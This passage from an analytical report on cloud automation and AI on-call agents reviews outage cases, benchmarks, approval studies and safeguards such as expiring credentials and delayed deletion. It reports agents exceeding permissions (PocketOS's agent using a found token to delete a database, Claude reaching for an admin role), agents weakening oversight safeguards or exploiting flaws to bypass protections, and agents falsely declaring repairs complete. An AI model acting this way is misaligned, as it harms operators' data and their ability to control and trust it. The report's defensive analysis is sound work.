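Many agents failed after finding the right repair. In 1,638 trials the agent took every action in the reference solution, but 41% of those trials still failed. In about half of the failures, the agent stopped too early, for example while a backlog was still draining or damaged records remained. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, sometimes by fixing a connection limit and then raising it too far. Agents that changed nothing more after the full fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes.

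Fu and colleagues give no human score on their own tasks, but they cite DBA-Bench, a database benchmark in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%.

Real outages can also overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about 60 faults into an application over an hour and called on the agent every two minutes. For each fault, the agent earned a third of a point for connecting the right alerts, another third for also locating the cause, and the last third for repairing it in time. Attempting a forbidden operation halved the score for the whole run. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents almost never completed a repair while the fault was active. An agent can reach a similar score without repairing anything. If it connects the alerts for 45 of 60 faults and locates 30 of the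 causes, it scores (45 + 30) / 180, or about 42%.

The schedule was deliberately harsh, with about six faults active at once. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes, and the agent had 110 seconds to work each time. A low repair score under these conditions is weak evidence of how the agent would perform on an ordinary night with one fault.

Like the benchmarks, evidence from agents at work suggests that they are better at monitoring systems than at changing them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own use of coding agents. OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without human help in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs for problems, but in only 25% of assignments to write code for running and serving models (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026)). The tasks differ in difficulty,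 but the gap matters when choosing what to delegate, because an on-call agent that is good at monitoring may be poor at writing code.

Anthropic uses Claude as first responder when the systems that build and test its code fail. Claude reads measurements, logs, code changes and the team's messages, and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, according to Anthropic's *Claude on call*. When 44 tests stopped running in one case, Claude traced the problem to a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off, and a person switched it back. Fixes usually arrive as pull requests for the engineer on call to review. Sachin Malhotra, who built the system, runs a separate agent with his permissions that gradually releases new features and can withdraw them. He says Claude isn't always right the first time but gives no error rate.

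Claude also decides, under written rules, which alerts can wait until morning. This is delegated authority even if it can change nothing else, though Anthropic describes it as relief from tedious alarms. A wrong decision could leave a fault unrepaired while everyone who could fix it is asleep.

### Whether an agent should take the first call

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argues that agents should take every alert and page a person only for "something genuinely novel". He says companies keep alarms rare because each one may wake an engineer, so they ignore small signs, such as a 3% slowdown or a slightly long queue, that often turn into outages later. An agent could investigate all of them. He adds that agents also write much of the new code, so systems now change faster than people can work out what broke. Under his proposal, the agent would suggest a fix and attach its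 evidence, and an engineer would judge it. Tane is building a company, Polylane, on this idea.

In the DynamoDB outage, an agent could have read the hundreds of alarms much faster than the team did, though Amazon Q's later mistake with the logs suggests the agent might not have picked the right alarm.

Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He accepts that agents will repair many outages but worries about the one they can't. A controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, and that complexity makes its behavior hard for people to predict. An agent facing a fault beyond its ability may try a repair, make things worse and try again instead of paging anyone. People then join late, when the effects of those attempts are mixed up with the original fault, and they may have to counteract an agent that is still acting.

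Hochstein gives no example of an outage that has gone this way, but one at Slack in 2021 came close. Slack's autoscaler, a much simpler program than an AI agent, shut down servers that engineers were using to investigate. The engineers could at least quickly work out what an autoscaler was likely to do next. Hochstein doubts that people will be able to predict agents the way they predict colleagues, and he cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal protections and finish their work.

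Tane's plan depends on the agent detecting its own failure, and the evidence on this point favors Hochstein. On Incident-Arena's tasks with several faults, agents carried out only part of the fix in 595 trials. They declared the repair complete in 549 of those trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed. An agent that wrongly judges its repair complete has no reason to page anyone. But the benchmark scored repairs, not decisions to ask for help, so an agent clearly instructed to page when in doubt might do better.

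The two also differ over who applies the repair. Hochstein assumes that the agent has permission to act alone. Tane mostly describes pull requests, which stop the agent from making matters worse by itself. But somebody has to be awake to approve them, and Tane also promises that engineers will sleep. His process diagram resolves this by allowing "automation or pull request", but Hochstein objects to the automation. Pull requests can also be unavailable when a company needs them, as they were for some GitHub users on August 17.

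Hochstein's objection applies much less to an agent that only investigates. Tane suggests starting there, by giving an agent read access, pointing it at one noisy alert and comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. A wrong diagnosis can still mislead people, as happened in Amazon's retail business in March 2026 when an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool. But the engineers would have only one fault and one wrong theory to deal with, and not a series of unknown changes as well.

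### What users' approval habits show

In a February 2026 study by Anthropic, new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reported. Among users with about 750 sessions of experience, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every action to stepping in when something looks wrong.

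The higher interruption rate is weak evidence that experienced users watch closely. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one before it starts, so they have less need to interrupt than users who have given up approvals and can object only by interrupting. The rate could therefore rise without any increase in attention. Some users may also just have been changing a default they disliked, a possibility Anthropic raises in the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

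Approving each action may never have provided much oversight. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless approval. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request in each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that judges each action automatically, blocked 89% of the same commands.

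The testers worked in a practice environment and had less to lose than they would on their own projects. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and published the figures to support making the classifier the default. Its data from real use is harder to interpret, because users chose their own mode and Anthropic examined only sessions its safety systems had flagged. Among those, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a production-level harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the classifier.

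People exercise judgment when a question is large enough to be worth reading. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval. This suggests that many of them have moved to intervening only when something looks wrong, and that the approvals they stopped giving were often a formality. The rejection rate doesn't show that they notice when something is wrong. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and nobody has published how often those users catch a harmful action in time.

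The habit is riskier in operations than in programming. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit, but the agent at PocketOS finished its deletion in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to interrupt. By Anthropic's count, only 17% of Claude Code sessions consist of operating software, so figures for all users mostly describe safer work. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, though its experiment gives little reason to rely on such reviews late in a long session.

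These findings also undermine Microsoft's advice to run Azure SRE Agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for whatever the team consistently approves. If the team has been approving out of habit, its approvals are weak evidence that the proposals were safe.

### How agents differ from controllers

Hochstein treats an on-call agent as a form of control automation, and it runs the same basic loop as a controller. But a controller can take only a few actions, so an engineer can work out the worst it could do. Azure SRE Agent can run any Azure command that its permissions allow. AWS limits its agent to a list of supported operations, which makes it more like a controller but prevents repairs such as Takayama's firewall rule.

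Agents also behave less consistently than controllers. Microsoft presents this as an advantage because an agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another, depending on the evidence. That flexibility could have helped at Reddit, where the autoscaler treated every missing registration as a dead server. But it makes testing less informative, because an agent that handled an outage well in rehearsal may handle the next one differently. Controllers can surprise people too, as the race condition in DynamoDB's DNS automation did. But AWS could then write a formal model of that automation and check every state in it, which nobody can do for a language model that composes its own commands.

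An agent can report what it found and why it proposes a change. Nolan complained that operators have to search through records to learn what their automation has done, and a good incident report from an agent would save them that work. Operators still need to check the explanation, though. Fu and colleagues cite one benchmark in which the agents' root causes were 76% accurate but only 38% of the diagnoses had a complete chain of evidence. In another, the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. An operator can check a proposed command and its target directly, but checking the reasoning may mean repeating much of the investigation.

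Autoscalers and AI agents differ most in how they acquire authority. An autoscaler can't look for another credential if AWS refuses its request, but the agent at PocketOS looked for one and found it. Inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account before a classifier stopped it. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behavior.

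When Azure SRE Agent lacks a permission, its approved way to get access is to ask a person for temporary use of theirs, even in Autonomous mode. This keeps the request visible, but adds another prompt that a tired engineer may approve without reading. Because the agent can borrow permissions, the ones a customer assigned at the start do not fully describe what it may end up doing.

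## What the cases share and where they differ

The table puts the cases under the five questions. Nine of them did damage, and Google's optimizers appear for comparison.

| Case | Who granted the authority? | How far did it reach? | Did people know it was active? | How did they learn what it had done? | How did they take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 2016 | Reddit, through its autoscaler and Puppet settings | Application servers and caches, in any number | No, they believed it was off | About a third of the servers vanished | They had switched it off, but Puppet restarted it |
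| Google network, 2016 | The engineers who started the rollout | Every site announcing Compute Engine's addresses | Yes, but not that the trial had failed | Dozens of alerts once the last site dropped out | They reversed the latest changes |
| Google network, 2019 | Google, for maintenance | Network control at several locations instead of one | Yes | An alert within about two minutes, the cause after more than an hour | They halted the software, then rebuilt lost data |
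| Google's optimizers | Owners and operators, or a default that Google announced | Limits, settings and rankings within fixed bounds | Yes | Dashboards and readable code | Opting out or returning to older rules |
| UniSuper, 2024 | Nobody on purpose; a blank field triggered a default | One entire private cloud | No | The private cloud disappeared | They could not, and rebuilt from backups |
| DynamoDB, 2025 | AWS | DynamoDB's addresses for a whole region | Yes | Alarms within four minutes, the cause after 50 | They stopped it and repaired the records by hand |
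| Cost Explorer, 2025 | Whoever configured the engineer's role | Anything the role allowed, including deletion | Yes | Amazon has not said | Amazon later required peer review |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Nobody; the agent found a token | PocketOS's whole Railway account | They knew about the agent, but not that it had the token | The production database was gone | They could not; Railway restored the data |
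| GitHub, 2026 | GitHub, which has not said who wrote the rule | The host service but not its sidecar | Yes | A search of about three hours | They moved traffic and stopped the load-balancing software |
| Buildkite, August 2026 | Buildkite | Workers, up to a doubled maximum | Yes | Nobody could start a build | They paused releases and enlarged the DNS service |

### What people did not know

In eight of the nine harmful cases, the responsible people knew the automation existed. In three of those cases, Google's 2016 rollout and the two involving AI agents, they had started it themselves.

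In several cases, engineers misjudged what the automation could affect. Google's staff knew in 2019 that the maintenance software could stop jobs, but not that maintenance at one location could stop network control at others. Amazon's engineers let Kiro make changes without realizing how broad its permissions were. Reddit's engineers understood their autoscaler's reach well enough to switch it off, and were wrong only in thinking it had stayed off. GitHub's engineers knew their autoscaler was running, but it measured the service and not the sidecar that was running out of capacity.

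UniSuper is the only case in which the authority itself was unknown. PocketOS comes close. Its founder knew about the agent and the token but did not know that the agent had found the token or that the token could delete production data.

People can lose track of their authority only if they once had a correct idea of it. That is true of Reddit and partly true of DynamoDB, where the original design was sound and later code changes introduced the race. But nobody appears to have ever known about UniSuper's deletion date or the full reach of Google's maintenance software. A display of running programs would have helped Reddit, but not Google in 2019, where the software was supposed to be running.

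### Bainbridge on the work left to people

Industrial engineers met similar problems long before cloud computing. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined them in process plants and aircraft cockpits. In her account, designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much of their work as possible, leaving them whatever tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operators also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

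Taking manual control of a plant requires practice. Experienced operators move its output to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner, and by the time they have to take over, the plant is already behaving abnormally. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

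Watching is difficult too, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice if an alarm fails. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk published in 2026 that applies Bainbridge's ideas to software outages, Reed gives the example of an autopilot that corrects for a faulty rudder. The autopilot keeps the aircraft straight until it reaches its limit and switches off, and then the aircraft suddenly veers to one side.

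Google's 2016 outage closely matches this part of Bainbridge's account. Rerouting hid the loss of one site after another until no sites were left, and nobody noticed that the failed trial's result was missing. At Buildkite, faster applications similarly hid that the DNS service was getting slower.

The cases give less support to the idea that people had lost their skills. Some of the engineers who repaired DynamoDB's records had built the automation but lacked practice in working without it. Reddit's team understood its mistake almost at once. At UniSuper, skill made no difference before the deletion because nobody knew there was anything to do.

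Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them manually, and that later operators would not have that experience. That worry could still apply. In 2025, AWS could still call on people who had built its DNS automation, but it won't always be able to.

Bainbridge recognized that some systems fail too quickly for people to rescue them. When a failure develops within seconds, she wrote, the automatic response has to be reliable whatever it costs. If engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Reddit's autoscaler did its damage in 16 seconds, and the agent at PocketOS did so in nine. By her reasoning, more attentive engineers would not have been the solution in either case.

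Remedies can also make a problem worse, which Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) call an "irony" in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They apply the term to their own field's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation. AWS, for example, had added DynamoDB's rollback record to speed up recovery, but the record ended up preventing it.

### Automation surprises

In the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots worked with computerized flight controls. Pilots were sometimes surprised by what the automation did or failed to do, and the researchers called these events automation surprises. Typically, the pilot enters an instruction and the system interprets it according to a mode the pilot doesn't realize is on. The pilot finds out when the aircraft does something unexpected. Sarter and Woods saw this as a breakdown in coordination between pilot and machine, not simply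 as human error or too much automation.

In *Making your Automation a Better Team Player*, Nolan (2023) described two common sources of such surprises in cloud operations. A program may act on its own in a way nobody intended, as when a faulty measurement leads an autoscaler to shrink a service to almost nothing. Or a person may start a program that does something they did not want, as happened at PocketOS.

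One of Nolan's examples is a real case in which the Kubernetes scheduler followed its settings and evicted the wrong jobs. In 2019 Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, started a new cluster of its database without setting a priority, so the new jobs received the company's default, medium. The existing production jobs had no priority at all. When the machines ran out of room, Kubernetes evicted a production job to make way for a new one. This set off a cascade that eventually removed every production job of that type.

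Nolan also warned about automation scattered across small scripts and scheduled tasks, because people forget about it. Automatic software upgrades are often on by default and run on all machines at about the same time, without operators being notified. She cited a March 2023 outage at the monitoring company Datadog as a case where such upgrades did serious damage. Staff at Reddit similarly weren't thinking about Puppet's half-hourly run.

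Almost every accident surprises somebody, so surprise is a broad explanation. It is most useful when someone held a specific wrong belief about what a machine was doing, as Reddit's engineers did. It explains less about UniSuper, where the misunderstanding was about a single blank field and nobody interacted with the deletion date over the next year.

FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, gives more specific criteria. An automated system should keep its users informed of its mode and intentions, report its own failures, avoid interfering with manual work and let people override it. Reddit's setup failed the last two, because Puppet reversed an engineer's manual change. Google's rollout software failed to report a problem in 2016. In UniSuper's case, nobody received any sign of what the software was going to do.

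### Automation as a teammate

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) bases its requirements for machines on how people work together. Teammates agree to pursue a joint activity, usually without saying so, and use small signals to show that they are still taking part. A machine that joins them should be predictable, accept redirection, make its status and intentions obvious, recognize when its partners are having trouble, and help direct their attention.

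Reddit's engineers gave a signal by stopping the autoscaler. A colleague who found it off during a migration would probably have asked why, but Puppet just restarted it. At AWS, the automation sent hundreds of alarms but did little to draw attention to the one that identified the cause. Engineers could still redirect the Enactors in one important way, by stopping them safely.

AI agents seem better suited to teamwork than autoscalers, since people can give them instructions in ordinary language and ask about their plans. But the agent at PocketOS, while doing a routine task in a test system, took a credential from an unrelated file and deleted a disk. This broke an agreement that most people would not think to write down, because an employee would normally understand that the task didn't include those actions.

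Writing the agreement down may not be enough. Reed describes a user who asked Claude to add a translation and to check with them before changing the phrase. Claude gave the work to a second agent and then approved it in the user's place, which led to an incident.

A helpful automated assistant can also mislead. Nolan cited research showing that specific recommendations make people less able to think of other explanations. Something similar may have happened at the start of the DynamoDB outage, when a diagnostic program pointed to the network and the responders concentrated on it. Reed reports a 2025 study in which nurses, compared with working without AI, performed 53% to 67% better when its predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The effects may differ in size for engineers, but they suggest that an assistant's average accuracy is a poor guide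 to how much harm its worst advice can do.

### Two larger samples

Nine cases are too few to show how often automation causes trouble or who has to fix it. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) uses a much larger sample, the public incident reports in the VOID, which Nash runs. She searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer", "self-healing" and "retry storm". She found 459 and narrowed them to 189 during an initial round of coding, or labeling by theme.

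Six labels recorded automation's part in an incident. Four marked whether it detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped with the solution, and the other two marked manual intervention and follow-up work. Automation often played several roles in the same incident, and people had to intervene in 75% of the incidents that involved it.

If that share refers to all 189 reports, people intervened in about 142 incidents. This is good evidence that published failures involving automation usually need a person to end them. But companies seldom publish reports about faults that their software repaired before customers noticed, so the share doesn't show that automation fails to correct itself three times out of four. The search would also miss any report that described automation in other words, so 189 out of 10,000 doesn't measure how often automation is involved in outages.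 None of the six labels records whether people understood what the automation could do.

Liu and colleagues report that management operations (planned changes such as upgrades, expansions and repairs) caused at least 58% of outages in Google's data center networks since 2018. Google counted an outage when test traffic showed packet loss or delay above a set threshold. The count therefore doesn't depend on which incidents the company chose to write up, which is a clear advantage over the VOID's data.

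However, management operations are a broader category than automation and include the work of the technicians who unplugged live cables. The figure is also a share of outages, not the risk that an operation will cause one. Each network undergoes a hardware repair every 35 minutes on average, or about 15,000 a year. If one repair a year caused an outage, the failure rate would be less than 0.01%. Google has not published the number of outages, so outsiders can't calculate the real rate.

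Google's figures over time are more informative. Relative to the size of its networks, serious incidents caused by operations were 73% less frequent in 2022 than in 2018, and their total duration was 82% shorter. A serious incident means that a network lost at least 5% of its test packets for at least five minutes. During those years Google was introducing the software layer that limits and checks changes. Liu and colleagues concede that they can't prove the layer caused the improvement, because customers would not tolerate a controlled experiment, but the layer was the company's main investment in reliability. If the layer was responsible, Google made its networks safer by restricting what automation could do, without going back to manual work.

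### Ordinary software faults

An engineer could object that these were ordinary faults and that the idea of delegated authority adds nothing. In *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, Hochstein (2026) doesn't mention authority when he sorts most major incidents into three areas: saturation, where a system reaches some limit; networking; and security systems that shut out legitimate users. He lists Buildkite's August outage under networking. He also considers migrations risky, because companies do them rarely and have less experience and weaker tools for them. Both Reddit and Buildkite were migrating when they went down.

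The objection holds for Google's 2016 outage and the DynamoDB outage. Both began with bugs that nobody could have found by asking what the software was allowed to do. If every unexpected effect of a bug counted as unknown reach, all software faults would be unnoticed delegation, and the term would be too broad to be useful.

A stricter test is whether somebody could have learned the dangerous fact beforehand by asking one of the five questions and looking up the answer. Reddit's engineers could have read in Puppet's configuration that it would restart the autoscaler. Google could have searched its database for deletion dates, as it did after the UniSuper outage. GitHub could have read its autoscaling rule, and Amazon could have checked what the engineer's role allowed. PocketOS could have found out what its token allowed, though Railway did not make this easy. In these five cases the automation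 acted within its settings or permissions, so someone looking only for a malfunction would have missed the problem.

Google's 2019 outage falls in between, because the two wrong settings were on record but the bug that made them dangerous was not. Buildkite's engineers already knew about their doubled maximum and planned to lower it later, so that part of the outage came from a postponed repair.

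### Hindsight

That test is easier to apply after an outage has shown which setting mattered. Before June 2019, Google's two wrong settings had done no harm, and nobody had an obvious reason to look them up. Reed describes a related effect, in which automation can seem to have a will of its own during an outage, but engineers who read the code afterwards find a predictable machine and wonder why anyone was confused.

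Hindsight can also lead investigators to stop too early. According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, people in many industries blame failures on the erratic behavior of those who work directly with a system, and tend to look no further for causes. Amazon's explanation that "user error" caused the Cost Explorer interruption fits this pattern, though Amazon also changed its access rules.

Warnings from before an outage are better evidence that it was foreseeable than judgments made afterwards. Reddit's engineers planned to stop the autoscaler because they expected it to interfere. Buildkite had planned to autoscale its DNS service. Another Railway customer had lost a database through the same request 11 days before PocketOS did, and Anthropic had published examples of its model taking other people's credentials. The AWS employee called the results of using AI tools "entirely foreseeable" only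 afterwards. No earlier warning has come to light about UniSuper's deletion date or the race in DynamoDB's DNS system.

Liu and colleagues also rely on hindsight when they judge that their safeguards prevented or reduced 84% of the serious outages that operations caused between 2018 and 2022, or would have done so. They add that newer outages are almost always unique and hard to prevent with simple principles, even in retrospect.

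### Published failures and unrecorded successes

Public postmortems are a selected sample, and this report narrows it further to cases that raise a question about what people knew. The cases therefore can't show that such gaps in knowledge are common or cause most outages. They do show that the gaps occur at experienced companies, and how they lead to damage. Chance also affects what becomes public. Outsiders know about Cost Explorer because four people talked to a newspaper, and about PocketOS because its founder was angry enough to write about it.

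Some of the missing cases are failures that were averted. Liu and colleagues could not fully list the outages their safeguards had prevented, because they found it infeasible to define what counts as a prevented outage.

Far more of the missing cases are ordinary successes. At its default setting, one Kubernetes autoscaler compares load with its target about two million times a year. Google's cooling system reads its sensors and chooses settings about 105,000 times a year. Almost nobody writes about these decisions when they turn out well. In Google's podcast interview *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, Nash says people talk too little about why systems work, and she gives experts most of the credit. If she is right, the successes are not evidence for leaving the software unsupervised.

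Nearly all decisions delegated to cloud automation succeed, but the harm is concentrated in a few events. The June 2019 outage alone accounted for 73% of the total duration of serious operations-related incidents in Google's data center networks from 2018 to 2022. Counting the successful maintenance jobs before that outage would have given no warning of it.

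## Ways to keep delegated authority visible and revocable

A company has to check in advance what its software could destroy and work out how to stop it, because a long run of successes isn't evidence of how much damage the software could do. Engineers already have several ways of doing this for autoscalers and maintenance programs. Some carry over to AI agents almost unchanged, while others work only on software with a short list of possible actions.

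### A register of permissions and planned actions

The simplest measure is to list every program that can change a live system, along with its owner, powers and credentials, and how to stop it. Nolan recommends running automation as proper services with status pages. She says the pages should also show each scheduled action with all its settings, and operators should be able to suspend or cancel it.

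A list of planned actions could have prevented the UniSuper outage, because the deletion date was in Google's records for about a year. But the list would have had to come directly from the database, since nobody knew about the date and staff writing the list from memory would have left it out. At Reddit, the list could have included Puppet's next run and the programs it would start, including the autoscaler. A list would have helped Google less in 2019, when part of the danger came from an undiscovered bug.

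An AI agent has few scheduled actions to list, because it works out each command as it goes. A company can list what the agent is allowed to access, but the list is incomplete if the agent can read files containing other credentials. *Back to the Future*, an article by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often leave credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. It adds that agents on employees' own computers are hard to record centrally. A useful register at PocketOS would have included the Railway token, which somebody would first have had to find by searching the files.

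### Separate identities that expire

NIST's specialists advise companies to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. A cloud provider can then log the agent's actions separately from its operator's and block the agent from doing things the operator is allowed to do. The credentials should last no longer than the task. For example, an agent sent to repair a web server at 2:00 might receive a credential that only lets it restart that server and expires at 2:30.

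Giving Kiro a separate identity would have protected Cost Explorer only if that identity lacked permission to delete. An identity copied from the engineer's role would have had the same permissions. At PocketOS, the agent could not have used the token it found if the token had expired soon after its last legitimate use. Some newer standards also tie a token to a secret key, so a copied token doesn't work without the key. This helps only if the agent can't read the key in another file.

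Expiry can also cause problems, as it did for Redshift during the DynamoDB outage. Narrow permissions are hard to choose for an agent. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how a company can grant an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. An agent with too little access will have some requests refused, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to do the task after a refusal. A company that narrows an agent's permissions therefore has to remove stray credentials that the agent could use instead.

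### Limits in the system that receives the command

Suppose a company has 1,000 servers, and its cloud provider accepts at most 20 removals a minute. A faulty program starts removing healthy servers, and an engineer steps in after ten minutes. By then the company has lost 10 × 20 = 200 servers. If there were no cap and the program removed servers as fast as in the Reddit outage, the company would have lost about 330 in 16 seconds.

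If the service has 1,000 servers and needs 700 to handle its traffic, a cap of 20 removals per minute gives engineers 15 minutes before users suffer. They also need an alert, because the program would still remove every server within 50 minutes.

A cap on how many servers can be removed per minute belongs in the system that carries out the requests, like the limit Google promised after its 2019 outage. If each program limits only itself, for example to 20 servers a minute, two faulty programs can together remove 40. A cap at the provider works on AI agents as well as autoscalers because the provider counts every removal, regardless of what requested it.

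Servers are nearly interchangeable, so the number lost is a fair measure of the damage, and losing one web server out of 1,000 does little harm. The harm from a single command can vary widely. One command may delete a temporary file, while another that differs only in a name may delete the only copy of a database. The harm depends on what the data is, who is using it and whether another copy exists, and the command contains none of that information. Even a cap of one command an hour would have let through the single request that deleted PocketOS's production data.

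The wording of a command may reveal nothing about what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

The receiving system can still accept only certain operations, as AWS does from its on-call agent, and refuse to delete a disk that is in use. Companies can also run an agent in a sandbox, an environment with few connections to anything else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Even with these restrictions, an agent can respect every permission and still go beyond its task, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out. For instance, an agent allowed to delete test servers might delete one that a colleague is using.

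### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion cuts off access to data at once but keeps the data for a set period. It would probably have made the outages at UniSuper and PocketOS brief, and it might have shortened the DynamoDB outage. The addresses would still have vanished, but engineers could have restored the deleted plan. The Enactors were failing because that plan was missing, so they might then have started working again.

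Keeping deleted data recoverable for a set period suits AI agents particularly well because nobody has to predict which command will do harm. The protection has to cover every route to deletion, and the agent must not have permission to purge the deleted data. The recovery period also has to be longer than the owner takes to notice the loss, and 48 hours is short for records that staff open once a month.

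A delay on deletion does not protect overwritten data, which needs a separate safeguard such as saved earlier versions. It also cannot reverse an email or a payment that an agent has sent. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, so that users do not have to treat all deletions as equally risky.

### An off switch that stays off

Reddit's engineers stopped the autoscaler, but Puppet restarted it. If they had instead withdrawn the autoscaler's permission to change anything at AWS, it could not have removed any servers after restarting. An off switch is most dependable when it removes authority in the system that carries out the commands. Many companies also have software that restores permissions from a recorded configuration, so their engineers would have to change that record too.

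The switch should show who used it and why, because people forget that they have turned something off, as Buildkite's engineers did. Reminding the engineer is safer than having the switch turn the program back on after an hour, which would solve this problem but recreate Reddit's.

An AI agent may hold several credentials, and scripts or other agents that it started may keep running after it stops. Engineers need a single switch that revokes all the credentials and stops everything the agent started, and the agent must not have permission to change that switch. However, stopping a program partway through a change can leave the system with the change incomplete.

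Speed also limits revocation. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast enough to interrupt an agent working through a long list of servers, but it might not have been fast enough to stop the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

### Practicing without the automation

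AWS would probably have discovered the problems that slowed its manual repair of DynamoDB's addresses if it had run an exercise without the Enactors. A team can practice the few steps that restore a known good set of DNS records, even though nobody can maintain all those records by hand. PocketOS would have learned from a trial restoration that its newest independent copy was three months old, and Railway might have learned how long it took to find a usable backup.

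*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes such exercises for people who supervise AI agents. These supervisors would regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. For example, an on-call team might investigate every tenth minor incident without its agent. Some repairs would take longer, and a company would notice the delays well before it saw any benefit.

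The same paper recommends separating roles so that nobody who benefits from an agent's output also approves it. The engineer who gave Kiro its task had both roles.

### De Vesine on feedback

Skilled engineers can still give a harmful command if the system doesn't show them what the command will do. In the 2024 conference talk *How your open loop control planes are causing outages*, Datadog engineer Laura de Vesine argues that control planes cause outages because they acknowledge a command without reporting its effect. De Vesine compares most control planes to archery, because an archer can't correct a shot in flight, whereas someone with a garden hose sees where the water lands and adjusts.

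Kubernetes is one of de Vesine's examples. An engineer who requests 200 replicas during an outage learns that the request is valid, but has to look elsewhere to find out whether the replicas have started. De Vesine has seen responders wait for the processor load to fall until they realize that something must have gone wrong with the new replicas.

Another of her examples ended in an outage. A service had two groups of servers, blue and green. Its release program put each new version on the green group first and gradually moved all the traffic there. It then updated the blue group and moved the traffic back. During one release, the program paused before this last step and posted a request for approval in a chat channel, where nobody noticed it. The traffic was still on the green group when someone started the next release. Each release began by shrinking the green group to a single replica,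 which was normally harmless but this time removed servers that were handling all the requests.

De Vesine wants a control plane to show the current state and the expected change where a person enters the command. If a service has 300 replicas and an engineer enters 200, the tool should ask whether to remove 100, because the engineer may have meant to add replicas. She would ask for confirmation only for unusually large or dangerous changes, so that people keep reading the questions. One user accidentally set a rule that replaced every letter "e" in Datadog's production logs with an asterisk. Showing a count of the affected entries and a few examples would have exposed the mistake.

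By this standard, Google's internal tool should have shown the operators that UniSuper's new private cloud would be deleted in a year. Companies often tell staff to check such things for themselves, which de Vesine calls "just asking humans to be better machines".

Nolan's evidence is a selection of outages, so it doesn't show how many outages better feedback would prevent. She also recommends other protections, such as letting fewer people make global changes. Feedback can also get lost between programs. In one case she cites, Slack engineers changed their DNS settings through the configuration tool Terraform and missed a critical warning as a result.

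The argument also applies to AI agents. The agent at PocketOS reportedly guessed that its request would affect only the test system. If Railway had first returned the names of the services using the volume, the agent would have had the information it lacked, though it might have gone ahead anyway. People who approve agents' actions also need to know what those actions will affect. In 31 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the approval prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. A tool can easily calculate the effect of changing the number of replicas. For an arbitrary script, it may have to run the script on a copy first, as PostgresAI did with database changes.

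### What approvals cost

Suppose a company has 40 agents that each take 30 actions an hour, and a person needs 20 seconds to review each action. Reviewing all 1,200 actions would take 6 hours and 40 minutes of work every hour, so the company would need seven people reviewing almost without pause. Even then, 20 seconds is rarely enough to find out who depends on a database.

Users faced with so many prompts stop reading them or switch them off. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had allowed all actions in advance. NIST's specialists compare the problem to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim approves one.

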